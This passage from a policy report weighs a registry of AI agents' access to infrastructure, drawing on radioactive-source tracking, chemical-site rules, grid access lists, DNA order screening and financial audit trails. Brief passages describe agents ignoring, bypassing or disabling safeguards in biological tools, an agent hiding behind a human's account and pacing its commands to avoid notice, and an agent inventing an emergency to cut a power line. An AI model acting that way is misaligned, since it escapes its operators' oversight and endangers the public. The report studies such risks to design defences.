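The NRC has considered closing the gap several times. In 2009 its staff recommended tracking category 3 sources, but the proposal failed when the commissioners split two to two. In 2017, after the second test, the staff advised against both tracking these sources and requiring sellers to verify licences with the regulator. The commissioners later ordered work on a verification rule anyway, and the staff sent them a draft (Dorman, 2022, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*).

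Commissioner Crowell supported the draft in his *Notation Vote Response Sheet* because it addressed the vulnerabilities GAO had found. Commissioner Wright, in his own *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, opposed the new duties on category 3 sellers. The commissioners tied two to two again in March 2024, and the NRC announced the end of the effort that April in *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024). According to GAO, the NRC had taken no further action on the check by March 2026. It had also postponed work on making licences harder to forge, which is now expected to be finished in early 2027.

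Much of the dispute is about which harms to count. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it still judges the risk of a dirty bomb mainly by prompt deaths and direct health effects from radiation. GAO also counts evacuations, clean-up and lost use of buildings. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that cost $156 million, although the caesium involved was less than a category 3 quantity. The designers of a tool access registry would also have to decide which harms to count, because a registry based only on deaths and injuries might leave out payment systems.

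### The chemical facility programme

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) registered sites rather than individual objects. The Department of Homeland Security began the programme in 2007 to keep terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, later ran it. The rules listed more than 300 chemicals, most with a threshold quantity. A site that reached a threshold had 60 days to complete an online survey about its holdings.

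CISA used the survey answers to decide which sites were high-risk and sorted those into four tiers. Only the high-risk sites then had to assess their vulnerabilities, write a security plan and accept inspections. More than 40,000 sites completed the survey over the years, and CISA ranked about 3,200 of them, or roughly 8 per cent, as high-risk towards the end of the programme.

Congress had authorised CFATS only for fixed periods, and on 28 July 2023 it let the authority lapse. CISA could no longer require surveys, inspect sites or enforce security plans. Sites could maintain their defences voluntarily, but they no longer had to report new chemicals, so the register began to go out of date at once. Congress had not renewed the programme by early 2025.

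In January 2024, almost six months after the lapse, an intruder broke into the online reporting tool through a vulnerable remote-access device. CISA notified the companies that June. It had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruder had copied any, but it could not rule out access to surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and personal details that companies had submitted for staff vetting. The system still held years of sensitive answers even though the legal duty to report had ended. A law creating a tool access registry should therefore specify what happens to the records if the registry closes.

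### Checking the record before granting access

For AI agents, the clearest lesson from the licence tests is to check a registration at its source before granting access. Suppose Tarn Automation wants its agent to control the pumps at Alder Valley Water and emails a certificate of registration. If the utility's engineer simply files it, he repeats the two vendors' mistake, since anyone can alter a document. He should look up the entry in the registry and issue a credential only if the principal, model version and requested permissions all match.

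Checking an entry is also useful only if the entry is reliable. The company that won a licence in 2016 had genuine paperwork but wasn't a real business. Before accepting Tarn's entry, the registry operator would need to confirm that Harrow Pump Services, the named principal, exists and has agreed to answer for the agent.

A utility that wants its pumps maintained may be tempted to skip the check, just as a vendor that wants a sale may be. The control system could prevent this by activating a credential only after the registry confirms it, but then no credential could be activated while the registry was offline. The NRC's emergency rule allows a day's grace, which would be too long for something as fast as an agent. During an outage, Alder Valley could instead issue a read-only credential and leave the pump settings to its own staff.

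Agents might also connect to high-consequence systems far more often than companies ship radioactive sources. If so, people could not interpret every registry entry, and the registry would need to record permissions in a form that software can compare.

### Making thresholds count combined access

A threshold applied to each connection separately would recreate the category 3 gap. For example, a registry that covered only waterworks supplying at least 100,000 people would miss a contractor whose agents control 12 small works supplying 9,000 people each. Together those works supply 108,000 people, and one stolen contractor login might put all of them at risk.

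The registry could add these connections up only if it had records of them, so the threshold for recording a connection has to be lower than the threshold for strict controls. CFATS worked this way, surveying many sites and inspecting a few. A small waterworks might file only the number of people it supplies and the agent's identifier, principal and model. The drawback is that the registry would hold many more entries, most of them for connections that never cause trouble.

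Totaling connections for each principal would not be enough, because a dishonest contractor could divide its work among shell companies, as the investigators did. The registry operator should also total connections for each deployer and each model, although shell companies that used different deployers and models could still stay below every threshold.

Radioactive sources are also easier to add up than permissions. The strengths of two sources of the same material can be added together, but two permissions may be far more dangerous together than either is alone. For example, one agent may be able to raise the chlorine dose and another to silence the chlorine alarm. Staff would probably catch a misuse of either permission quickly, but might not if both were misused at once. A simple total would not reveal this risk, so someone who understands the plant would have to review the combinations.

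### Protecting the list itself

An attacker who stole a copy of the registry would learn which waterworks accept commands from outside software, which contractor sends them and at what hours, and could then target the contractor with the weakest security. The source tracking system reduces exposure by limiting what each user can see. Nextgov's *NRC rule creates Web system to track nuclear material* (2006) reported that companies would have access only to information about their own material and facilities, and that other government agencies would get limited access. These limits stop users from browsing other records, but may not stop an intruder who takes over the server.

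Each utility could keep its own full records, while the registry operator held only the agent's identifier, the principal's name and an emergency contact. Someone who broke into the central registry would then learn much less than from a complete list, and a break-in at one utility would expose only that utility's connections.

However, this design would weaken the registry's main functions. If a model proved faulty, the operator would have to ask every utility whether it used that version and wait for the replies. The operator also could not add up small connections, or compare the permissions a utility had granted with those the deployer had reported. Small utilities might protect their records less well than a national agency would. Even the short central list would help an attacker by showing which contractors serve the most utilities.

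As a compromise, the central registry could hold the principal, the model version and the number of people the utility supplies, because warnings and totals depend on them. The utility or an independent escrow company could keep the exact permissions, working hours and network details. The registry's operator could issue a warning within minutes, but would still have to request the details before comparing permissions. Deleting old records would further limit the damage from a break-in, although investigators might need them if a utility discovered an intrusion months after it began.

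## Access lists at power grids and DNA synthesis companies

Electricity companies in North America keep their own lists of who may operate their control systems, and auditors check the lists. Companies that make synthetic DNA also decide whom to serve and what to supply, though mostly under voluntary rules. In both industries, the company that owns the interface makes the decision and keeps the record, which is a working alternative to a central registry. But the rules were written for human users, and they suit agents better in some places than in others.

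### How electricity companies control access

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's security rules, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards cover the computer systems that run larger power stations, long-distance transmission lines and the control centres that balance supply with demand.

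Each system has an impact grade of high, medium or low. According to the Federal Register (2025), the grade depends on what the equipment does and the risk it could pose to the grid's reliable operation. The access rules in NERC's *CIP-004-7* apply mainly to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that outside computers can reach over a network.

Suppose a transmission company hires an engineer who needs remote access to a control centre. Before granting it, the company must confirm her identity, check her criminal record for the past seven years, train her in security and authorise the access based on need. If she works for a contractor, the company must verify that her background check met the same standard.

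Every calendar quarter, Fellside must confirm that everyone with active access has an authorisation record. One example NERC gives of good evidence is a comparison of the company's list of authorised people with the list of accounts on the system. This comparison is similar to the credential balance described earlier, and it shows that a regulator can require such a check across a whole industry. At least every 15 months, Fellside must also review whether each account's privileges are correct and necessary.

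If the engineer leaves, Fellside must remove her remote access within 24 hours. If she changes jobs within the company and Fellside decides that she no longer needs the access, it must remove it by the end of the next day. On high-impact systems, it must also change any shared account passwords she knew, normally within 30 days.

The companies keep the lists themselves and must keep evidence of compliance for at least three years. NERC grades violations by severity. A quarterly check that is less than ten days late falls in the lowest class, and missing two in a row falls in the highest.

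These rules remain in force in late 2026, but their replacement has been approved. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified standards in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Their main purpose is to accommodate virtual machines, which let one physical computer do the work of several. CIP-004-8 also extends the rules on granting and removing remote access to more medium-impact systems, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024).

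Companies with only low-impact systems are exempt from CIP-004-7, which leaves a gap like the one for category 3 radioactive sources. FERC (2026) has approved separate rules that require these companies to authenticate remote users, because someone might coordinate an attack across many small systems. The exemption matters more each year because, as Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap*, NERC has found that the grid's operations increasingly depend on low-impact systems. A NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association conceded that operating conditions are changing faster than NERC revises its standards.

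### An agent under rules written for people

Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the CIP standards since 2013, says they do not mention AI. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, he describes an early 2026 discussion in which well-known grid security specialists considered how to expand the standards to allow AI to do so. Some existing rules would be easy to apply to AI.

| Rule for people | When it applies | Fit with an agent |
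|---|---|---|
| Identity and criminal record check | Before access, then every seven years | Poor, since an agent has no past conduct to check and its model can change overnight |
| Security training | Before access, then every 15 months | Poor; the nearest equivalent is testing the agent |
| Authorisation based on need | Before access | Good |
| Match between access and authorisations | Every quarter | Good, if the agent has its own account |
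| Review of privileges | Every 15 months | Good, but slow |
| Removal of remote access | Within 24 hours of a person's departure | Partial, because an agent is never dismissed |

The quarterly check covers "individuals", so, read literally, it could miss an agent's own account. The 15-month review covers all user accounts, so it should include the agent's, but possibly more than a year after the agent began work.

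Alrich opposes any change that would let agents qualify for access as if they were vetted employees. He argues that nobody can know in advance whether an agent might, for example, invent an emergency and cut off a power line. If it did, the supplier could block that mistake but could not be sure of preventing a variation. He concludes that agents should never control or monitor the grid, which he says needs complete certainty.

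That standard would also exclude every human operator, so it can't justify excluding only agents. But Alrich is right that a background check relies on a person's history, and an agent with a new model has almost none. A company that wanted to admit agents would need to replace the check with tests of the particular model and software, and repeat them after every update.

Alrich does not object to an authorised person taking advice from an AI system. He says the CIP rules would not apply to the system because it could not affect the grid within 15 minutes. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how carefully the person reads the advice. If an engineer approves 200 suggested commands in a shift without checking them, the AI system is in effect operating the grid, even though Fellside's access list includes only the engineer.

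### Government guidance on AI in control systems

Governments have begun to issue advice on AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Two of its recommendations come close to a tool access registry. It recommends that owners keep an inventory of their AI components and any other components that rely on them, and that they set up their logs to distinguish an AI system's identity from those of ordinary users and machines.

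Other CISA recommendations would reduce the number of connections that need a registry entry. CISA prefers designs in which the control network sends data out to an AI system without giving it permanent access. An agent that only receives this exported data would fall outside the registry. CISA also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.

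CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI and may need an internet connection to use it. It tells owners to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain these features and state where the models run, and that specify when the owner can turn the features off. Without such a contract, a utility could unknowingly leave this AI out of its inventory.

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advised organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, strictly control their privileges and use strong identity management. The full guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists accountability as a separate category of risk and notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Some organisations are therefore already using agents for more than the low-risk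 tasks the guidance recommends.

CISA's guidance is voluntary. Lovejoy (2026), writing for the Internet Security Alliance, says existing policies often do not require companies to inventory or register agents. She wants organisations to maintain a registry of all AI systems and agents in critical environments. She presents this as the view of Kyndryl, a technology services company that has a commercial interest in the requirement because it promotes its own agent registry. However, CISA's inventory is meant to close the same gap she describes.

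### How DNA companies screen orders

Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a policy guide from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 at just 30,000 letters. Researchers who built the poliovirus from scratch in 2002 spent $300,000, and the equivalent material now costs less than $1,000.

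A careful DNA synthesis company screens both the customer and the sequence before it ships an order. Customer screening establishes who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, based on evidence such as their employer, publications and sanctions lists. Sequence screening compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences. It is cheap, and free software can do it. Customer screening costs more because staff often do it by hand. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer.

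Leading companies have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but many of the about 200 gene synthesis companies worldwide do not screen well. In 2025 IFP staff received a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome at a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. A study that year suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other experts disputed its methods, though IFP says several unpublished studies support the study's general conclusion.

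Each order gives a DNA synthesis company the customer's identity and a sequence, which could form a useful record. But IFP finds that poor record-keeping makes it hard to trace misused DNA to its manufacturer. Companies also have little commercial reason to improve, because a company that screens pays the cost itself while everyone benefits from preventing an attack.

In June 2026, IFP reported that governments had not yet implemented mandatory screening. The US Congress had a bipartisan bill before it, the EU had included screening in its planned Biotech Act, the UK had made mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand had introduced legislation. US funding rules had already led one German company to adopt a better screening tool, because its customers wanted to qualify for federal research grants.

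### Access to biological software and laboratories

An agent can contribute to dangerous work well before anyone orders DNA. Specialised AI tools help biologists design proteins and genomes, and Carter's paper *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes controlling who can use them. The paper, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. It recommends stricter access for more dangerous tools, and that the platforms that host the tools verify each user's identity and legitimacy.

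Under Carter's framework, as under the grid's rules, the interface owner would keep a list of approved users. The framework also emphasizes fairness, since a strict check could exclude legitimate scientists who lack a well-known employer. Verifying a scientist would not reveal whether she had given an agent her access, so a platform would need to ask about that separately.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents could help untrained people choose and operate biological tools that normally require expertise. Agents could also help experts combine several tools to design something more dangerous than they could have produced before. The Forum says the first steps are already possible, since recent tests found that agents can select and operate some of these tools.

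Experiments cited by the Frontier Model Forum suggest that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. This favours controls that the agent cannot alter, such as an account on a server the platform runs. For riskier work, the Forum suggests access limits, extra authorisation, logging and human review. It also wants developers to monitor the whole series of tool calls, since each call may look harmless on its own. Developers can do this for their own agents, but the Forum acknowledges that they cannot monitor the wider ecosystem of biological tools.

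Automated laboratories connect this software to physical experiments. An early example is Coscientist, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that Boiko and colleagues described in *Nature* in December 2023. They asked it to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction. Coscientist searched the web for reaction conditions, chose the chemicals and wrote code to control a robot that measures and mixes liquids. When its code for a heating unit failed, it read the unit's documentation and fixed the error. The researchers moved plates between machines by hand but left the decisions to the system. Both reactions produced the intended chemicals.

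These reactions were routine chemistry, so the experiment is little evidence of whether an agent could make a pathogen. But it shows how an access list could mislead. The robot ran ordinary code, and a laboratory that recorded only whose account had submitted it would have listed a chemist instead of the agent.

### What the lists would miss

The same thing could happen at an electricity company. Suppose Fellside's engineer gives an agent her password so that it can deal with alarms overnight. The quarterly check would correctly find an authorised person with a matching account, and the 15-month review would correctly find that her privileges suit her job, but neither would reveal that the agent is using her account.

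| Route | Grid access list | DNA company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a person's account | Engineer | Researcher |
| Agent works through a contractor | Contractor's employee | Contract laboratory |
| Person acts on an agent's advice | Engineer | Researcher |
| AI is built into equipment | No entry | No order, if the laboratory prints its own DNA |

In the first three cases, DNA companies have one advantage over power grids, because sequence screening examines the order itself. A dangerous sequence should raise an alarm whether a professor or an agent submitted it. The grid's access rules contain no comparable check on commands. A control system could provide one by refusing commands outside safe limits, whoever sent them, but many harmful commands are safe in other circumstances. For example, disconnecting a power line is routine during maintenance but dangerous when the neighbouring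 line has already failed.

A benchtop synthesiser prints DNA in the laboratory, so an agent that controlled one would not need to place an order that a DNA company could screen. Any screening would have to happen in the machine itself. IFP says nobody is working full-time on securing these devices.

Contractors are a weakness even without agents. In an article about the trouble companies have with suppliers' access, *Enforcement Explained*, ReliabilityFirst, one of the bodies that enforce NERC's rules, reports many recent failures to meet the 24-hour deadline. Fellside depends on a contractor to report that an employee has left. If the contractor forgets, an agent using the former employee's account could keep working for months. Fellside would be even less likely to hear that the contractor had replaced the agent's model, since no CIP rule mentions models.

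The simplest remedy is to give every agent its own account and forbid people from lending theirs to agents. If companies then followed CISA's advice on logging, they could easily pick out an agent's actions. The ban would still be hard to enforce, because an engineer who wants help tonight may not wait two weeks for an approved account. Companies could look for signs of sharing, such as commands sent around the clock or faster than a person could type them, but they would miss a careful agent that sent one command an hour.

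### Sector lists or one shared registry

When interface owners keep the access lists, the people who control access know the systems. Fellside's engineers know which substation feeds a hospital and which privileges would be dangerous there. They can also close an account at once, while an official at a national registry would have to call them first. Because the lists already exist, a regulator could extend the quarterly check to agents and add a column for the model, and auditors who know the systems could inspect the results.

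Separate lists cannot show how many sites depend on one model, even if each regulator collects the lists from its own sector. If Tarn Automation, which runs the pump agent at Alder Valley Water, also ran agents for Fellside, the water regulator would have no reason to warn electricity companies about a fault in the model. Separate lists also could not expose a buyer who splits a dangerous sequence among five DNA companies. The Frontier Model Forum notes that newer screening tools can detect some sequences that arrive in fragments, but a company can apply them only to the orders it receives.

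The extent of this dependence is unknown. Crichton, Ji and colleagues reviewed reports on AI in the finance, energy and water sectors for *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (2024). They could not determine how many organisations used AI or for what, and they found no explicit examples of generative AI in operational technology. Their review predates most of the growth in agents, so such examples probably exist now, and the overall use of AI may be even harder to determine. They recommended that the sectors consider a central analysis centre for AI safety and security. Such a centre would need comparable data from every sector, which separate lists in different formats would not provide.

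Infrastructure operators differ greatly in money and staff, which complicates the case for local lists. A small electricity company may have one person responsible for all its computers. A shared registry could give such companies a standard form and warnings about faulty models, but they would still have to find their own agents.

IFP's analysis of DNA screening is a guide to how complete a shared registry must be. IFP and an outside biosecurity expert modelled an attacker who tries to order dangerous DNA. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 per cent made little difference, but the benefit grew quickly above 50 or 60 per cent, and IFP set a target of 80 per cent. The benefit comes from deterrence, because an attacker who does not know which companies screen risks triggering an investigation with every order. IFP compares this to hidden tracking devices in cars, which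 sharply reduced theft in some American cities even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one.

These figures come from IFP's assumptions about attackers and would only partly apply to agents. Deterrence could stop a contractor from deliberately hiding an agent, but not an engineer from forgetting to register one. For forgotten agents, a registry with 80 per cent coverage would miss the other 20 per cent.

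IFP opposes public lists of the companies that screen DNA orders, because attackers would use them to find the companies that do not. A public list of utilities that report their agents would similarly reveal those that keep poor records. Participation should therefore be confidential. Requiring every utility to report by law would also make it harder for attackers to guess which ones had failed to comply.

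The best arrangement is probably the compromise suggested earlier, in which owners keep the full lists and a shared registry holds only a few fields. Grid companies could start first, since they already compile the necessary list every quarter. They could send those fields to the registry after each check and report a change of model immediately. DNA synthesis companies would take longer, because most would first need a legal duty to keep proper records, and they would have to ask customers whether an agent had placed the order.

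## Financial registers: trading orders, algorithms and technology suppliers

Financial regulators already collect comparable records from thousands of companies, whereas power grids and DNA companies keep separate access lists. American exchanges and brokers report their stock and options orders to one database. European investment firms label the algorithms behind their trades, and European banks and insurers file a yearly list of their technology suppliers. Experience with these records shows what a large register costs, what errors it contains and who objects to it, although regulators did not design them for AI agents.

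### How American regulators follow an order

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, found its data too poor to reconstruct the day's orders. In 2012 it told the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA reported it complete in July 2024.

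According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and brokers report to the consolidated audit trail when an order originates or arrives, when they send it to another company, and when anyone changes, cancels or executes it. Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares, and the broker passes the order to a second firm, which sends it to an exchange. The broker, the second firm and the exchange each report their own step with an identifier for the order. The audit trail's operator, a FINRA subsidiary, uses these identifiers to link the steps and gives the whole chain one number.

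CAT's operator takes days to join the steps of an order. It used to produce a provisional chain by 9 p.m. on the next trading day and a final one by 8 a.m. on the fifth. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) reports that the SEC no longer requires the provisional version unless a regulator asks for it. CAT therefore helps investigators after the event but cannot stop a bad order.

Regulators justify the system by what older records leave out. When the SEC wants a customer's name, it still uses electronic blue sheets, which brokers supply in response to individual requests. Blue sheets list completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they are poorly suited to detecting spoofing, in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel so that others misjudge the demand for a share.

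A single exchange also sees too little of the market. FINRA (2026) counts 29 exchanges and about 40 alternative trading systems, and says trades commonly involve several of them. Its own earlier database did not directly receive orders placed on exchanges. FINRA now uses CAT to look for spoofing and insider trading across all these venues, and to reduce the data it has to request from brokers. FINRA has an interest in CAT because its subsidiary runs it. But SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, asks for new management rather than closure in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, despite years of complaints about the cost.

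The chain of identifiers would help with agents that work through contractors. At Alder Valley Water, a pump command might pass from Harrow Pump Services to Tarn Automation, then to Tarn's agent, and then to the controls. If each company passed on an identifier with the instruction, an investigator could trace the command back to the person who asked for the work. The connection record would contain only the last identifier, so the companies would have to keep the rest in their activity logs.

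### Why the system cost more than planned

When the SEC approved the plan for CAT in 2016, it expected the system to cost $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was more than four times that.

| | 2016 plan | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Records per trading day | 58 billion | About 611 billion (2024) |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (2025 budget) |
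| Cost per million records | $3.82 | About $1.61 |

The last row is a rough calculation, because it divides a 2025 budget by 2024 volumes. It suggests that each record cost less than half of what the SEC expected, and that the overrun came from the number of records. A typical day produced 8.8 billion options quotes in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025.

The SEC has since eased the operator's requirements. It cut the required data retention period from six years to five in 2025, and to three in March 2026. The March changes also relaxed some processing deadlines and capped spending. The SEC (2026) expected these changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

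A tool access registry could avoid this growth if it recorded connections and left individual commands to activity logs. If it covered 50,000 connections, and each produced two reports when it began and four confirmations a year, it would receive 300,000 reports in the first year, fewer than CAT receives in an average second. If it recorded every command instead, and each connection carried one a minute, it would receive about 26 billion records a year. However, connection records would cost far more apiece than records of stock orders, because people would have to check many of them.

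### The fight over who pays

In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges and FINRA pass all their CAT costs on to brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the plan, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. According to National Law Review's *Court Sends SEC Back to the Drawing Board* (2025), the court objected that the exchanges could pass on all the costs while keeping control of the budget, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the CAT intact.

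The SEC approved a replacement funding model in March 2026. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or other body responsible for the market each pay a third of the cost assigned to a trade. The same two challengers returned to court within days. In its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), SIFMA, the brokers' association, supported their challenge and their request to suspend the new model.

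FINRA blames the way the owners make decisions. Important decisions need 19 of 28 votes, and four groups of exchanges together hold 21, so two groups can be enough to block a proposal. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees the more than 40 per cent of share trading that takes place off exchanges. Eleven years after first proposing a way to fund the system, the owners still had no permanent one.

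On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC still considers the system necessary and would leave reporting largely unchanged. Brokers would probably still bear much of the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which are likely to pass them on. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. According to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*, published while the SEC was still considering the idea, changes were not expected before late 2027.

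The proposal's main advantage is that the body deciding what to collect would also have to defend the budget. A tool access registry should have the same arrangement from the start. If AI developers ran it and utilities paid for it, the developers could add fields at no cost to themselves. Companies could still object to the expense of reporting, and the best reply is that regulators would otherwise have to gather the same information by hand. The SEC says that before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), piecing together market-wide activity from separate sources was slow and prone to error.

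### Removing investors' names

The original plan for CAT included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal campaign group, argues that Congress never authorised this collection and has called the order that funded it unlawful (NCLA, 2025). A class action in Texas also disputes whether CAT is constitutional. Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* reports that the judge paused the case in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the system, and he later extended the pause to July 2026.

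The SEC has withdrawn the requirement in stages. In 2020 it let the operator stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of people in the United States. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the operator delete the personal data already in the system.

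CAT now gives each customer a code, which lets regulators follow that customer's orders across brokers and markets without knowing who the customer is. If the pattern looks suspicious, they ask a broker for the name. This is the best answer to the privacy objection because it preserves most of the system's value for surveillance. It does not satisfy people who object to the government following lawful trades at all, and regulators still have to maintain the older system for requesting names.

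Some proposals for AI agents also use pseudonymous identifiers, but a registry of dangerous connections could not hide the responsible party this way, because a utility's staff need someone to call. Most principals would be companies, and the registry would need little personal data about their employees. Harrow's record, for example, lists a duty engineer's phone number but no name. The registry could show a self-employed contractor's name only to the utilities he works for.

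### Labels for trading algorithms

Since January 2018, European rules have required investment firms to record whether a person or an algorithm was responsible for a trade. *RTS 22* (2016), the technical standard behind the rules, gives market abuse as a reason. If an algorithm chooses where and how to trade, its choices may cause the abuse, so supervisors need to be able to identify the algorithm.

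In transaction reports, firms separately identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision to invest and the one responsible for how the trade is carried out. Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* defines the second decision as choosing the trading venue, the firms that receive the order or any conditions on its execution. If a fund manager decides to buy shares and an algorithm picks the exchange, the report identifies the manager for the first decision and the algorithm for the second.

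The distinction would be useful at a waterworks. Suppose a manager sets a target for water pressure and an agent chooses the pump speeds to achieve it. If a pipe bursts, investigators need to know whether the target was unsafe or the agent chose badly. If the log named only the agent, the manager's choice of target would be wrongly attributed to it.

The investment firm chooses the algorithm's label, which does not disclose any source code. A supervisor can therefore group an algorithm's trades without learning how it works, which answers much of the concern about trade secrets. The label also takes up little space in a message. Under Equiduct's *Record Keeping Specification*, written for members of a European trading venue, orders carry short codes, which the venue matches to full identifiers that members send separately. An agent's commands could carry a short code in the same way, and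 the utility could keep the list matching codes to full identifiers.

However, because firms choose their own labels, two firms that buy the same algorithm will each label it differently. A supervisor who found a fault in the algorithm at one firm could not use that firm's label to find it at the other. Labels for agents would have the same limitation unless each record also named the model in a standard form.

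European supervisors also define algorithmic trading broadly. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* summarises guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), under which trading is algorithmic if an algorithm sets any parameter of the order, even when a human intervenes. The exceptions are algorithms that only route orders or process completed trades. Under a similar rule for power grids, an agent would appear in the record if it chose any part of a command, even if an engineer approved the command.

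Firms may not know that they are using an algorithm. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports ESMA's concern about algorithms inside systems that firms buy from suppliers. Firms remain fully responsible for these algorithms under the trading rules, so they have a strong reason to ask suppliers what their products contain. A registry could give utilities the same reason.

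### When a change needs a new label

Britain kept the rule on labels after leaving the EU. It appears in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, which requires a unique label for "each set of code or trading strategy". Firms could disagree about when a changed algorithm needs a new label. One might issue a new label after correcting a single line of code, while another might keep the old label after rewriting the whole program because the strategy was the same.

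Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* says the main trading rules never defined what makes a strategy distinct, so firms can interpret them differently. ESMA's 2026 guidance describes a strategy as a set of decision logic that one or more algorithms implement. Under that definition, a firm could move the same logic to new software without creating a new strategy.

A separate rule on testing is a better model for agents. CMS reports that firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, meaning one that may alter its behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. They must also approve the change and record when they made it. This rule does not govern when a firm needs a new label, but it covers changes in behaviour, which matter more for an agent than code edits by its deployer.

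Here is how the testing rule might apply to Tarn's pump agent:

| Change | Does Tarn's code change? | Could the agent behave differently? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn corrects a spelling mistake in a log | Yes | No | None |
| The developer updates the model | Perhaps not | Yes | Test and record the new version |
| Tarn rewrites the agent's instructions | Perhaps not | Yes | Test and record the new version |
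| Tarn adds a tool for chlorine dosing | Yes | Yes | Ask the utility for new permission first |

The agent could keep the identifier HPS-PUMP-0417 through all these changes and get a new version number after each material one. Investigators could then follow its whole history and see which version was running on a particular night. If Tarn replaced the identifier each time, that history would be split across several identifiers.

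The testing rule still depends on somebody making a change and knowing about it. A trading firm can see when its own programmers alter its code, but Tarn might not know that the developer had updated the model, so its contract would have to require advance notice. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks could also behave differently from one week to the next without anyone modifying it, so the utility would need to test it at regular intervals as well as after updates.

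### The European register of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law intended to keep financial companies running when their technology fails. Since 2025 it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to send a national regulator an annual register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The regulator passes the register to the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets.

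The register is a set of linked tables. Suppose Marlow Bank rents computers from Stratus Hosting to process card payments. One table identifies Stratus, another describes the contract, and a third lists card payments as a critical function. Shared reference numbers connect the entries. If Stratus fails, a supervisor can find every critical function that depends on it, at Marlow and at other banks.

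This works across companies only if they all identify Stratus in the same way. According to cash-online's *Dora*, suppliers need a legal entity identifier, a code that identifies a company worldwide, or a European equivalent. A tool access registry could use the same codes for principals, deployers and developers, but it would still need a standard code for each version of a model.

### Errors in the register

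In 2024 the European authorities held a voluntary trial. According to ESMA (2024), almost 1,000 financial companies sent in registers, and 6.5 per cent of these passed every data-quality check. Half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks.

The 6.5 per cent figure makes the data look worse than they were. Vixio's *EU Authorities Signal DORA Reporting Progress On Track* reports 235,000 failures among more than 9 million data points, or about 2.5 per cent. The average register had more than 9,000 data points, so even a company with an error rate of one in a thousand would expect about nine failures. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* adds that 86 per cent of the errors were missing mandatory information, which companies could leave out during the trial.

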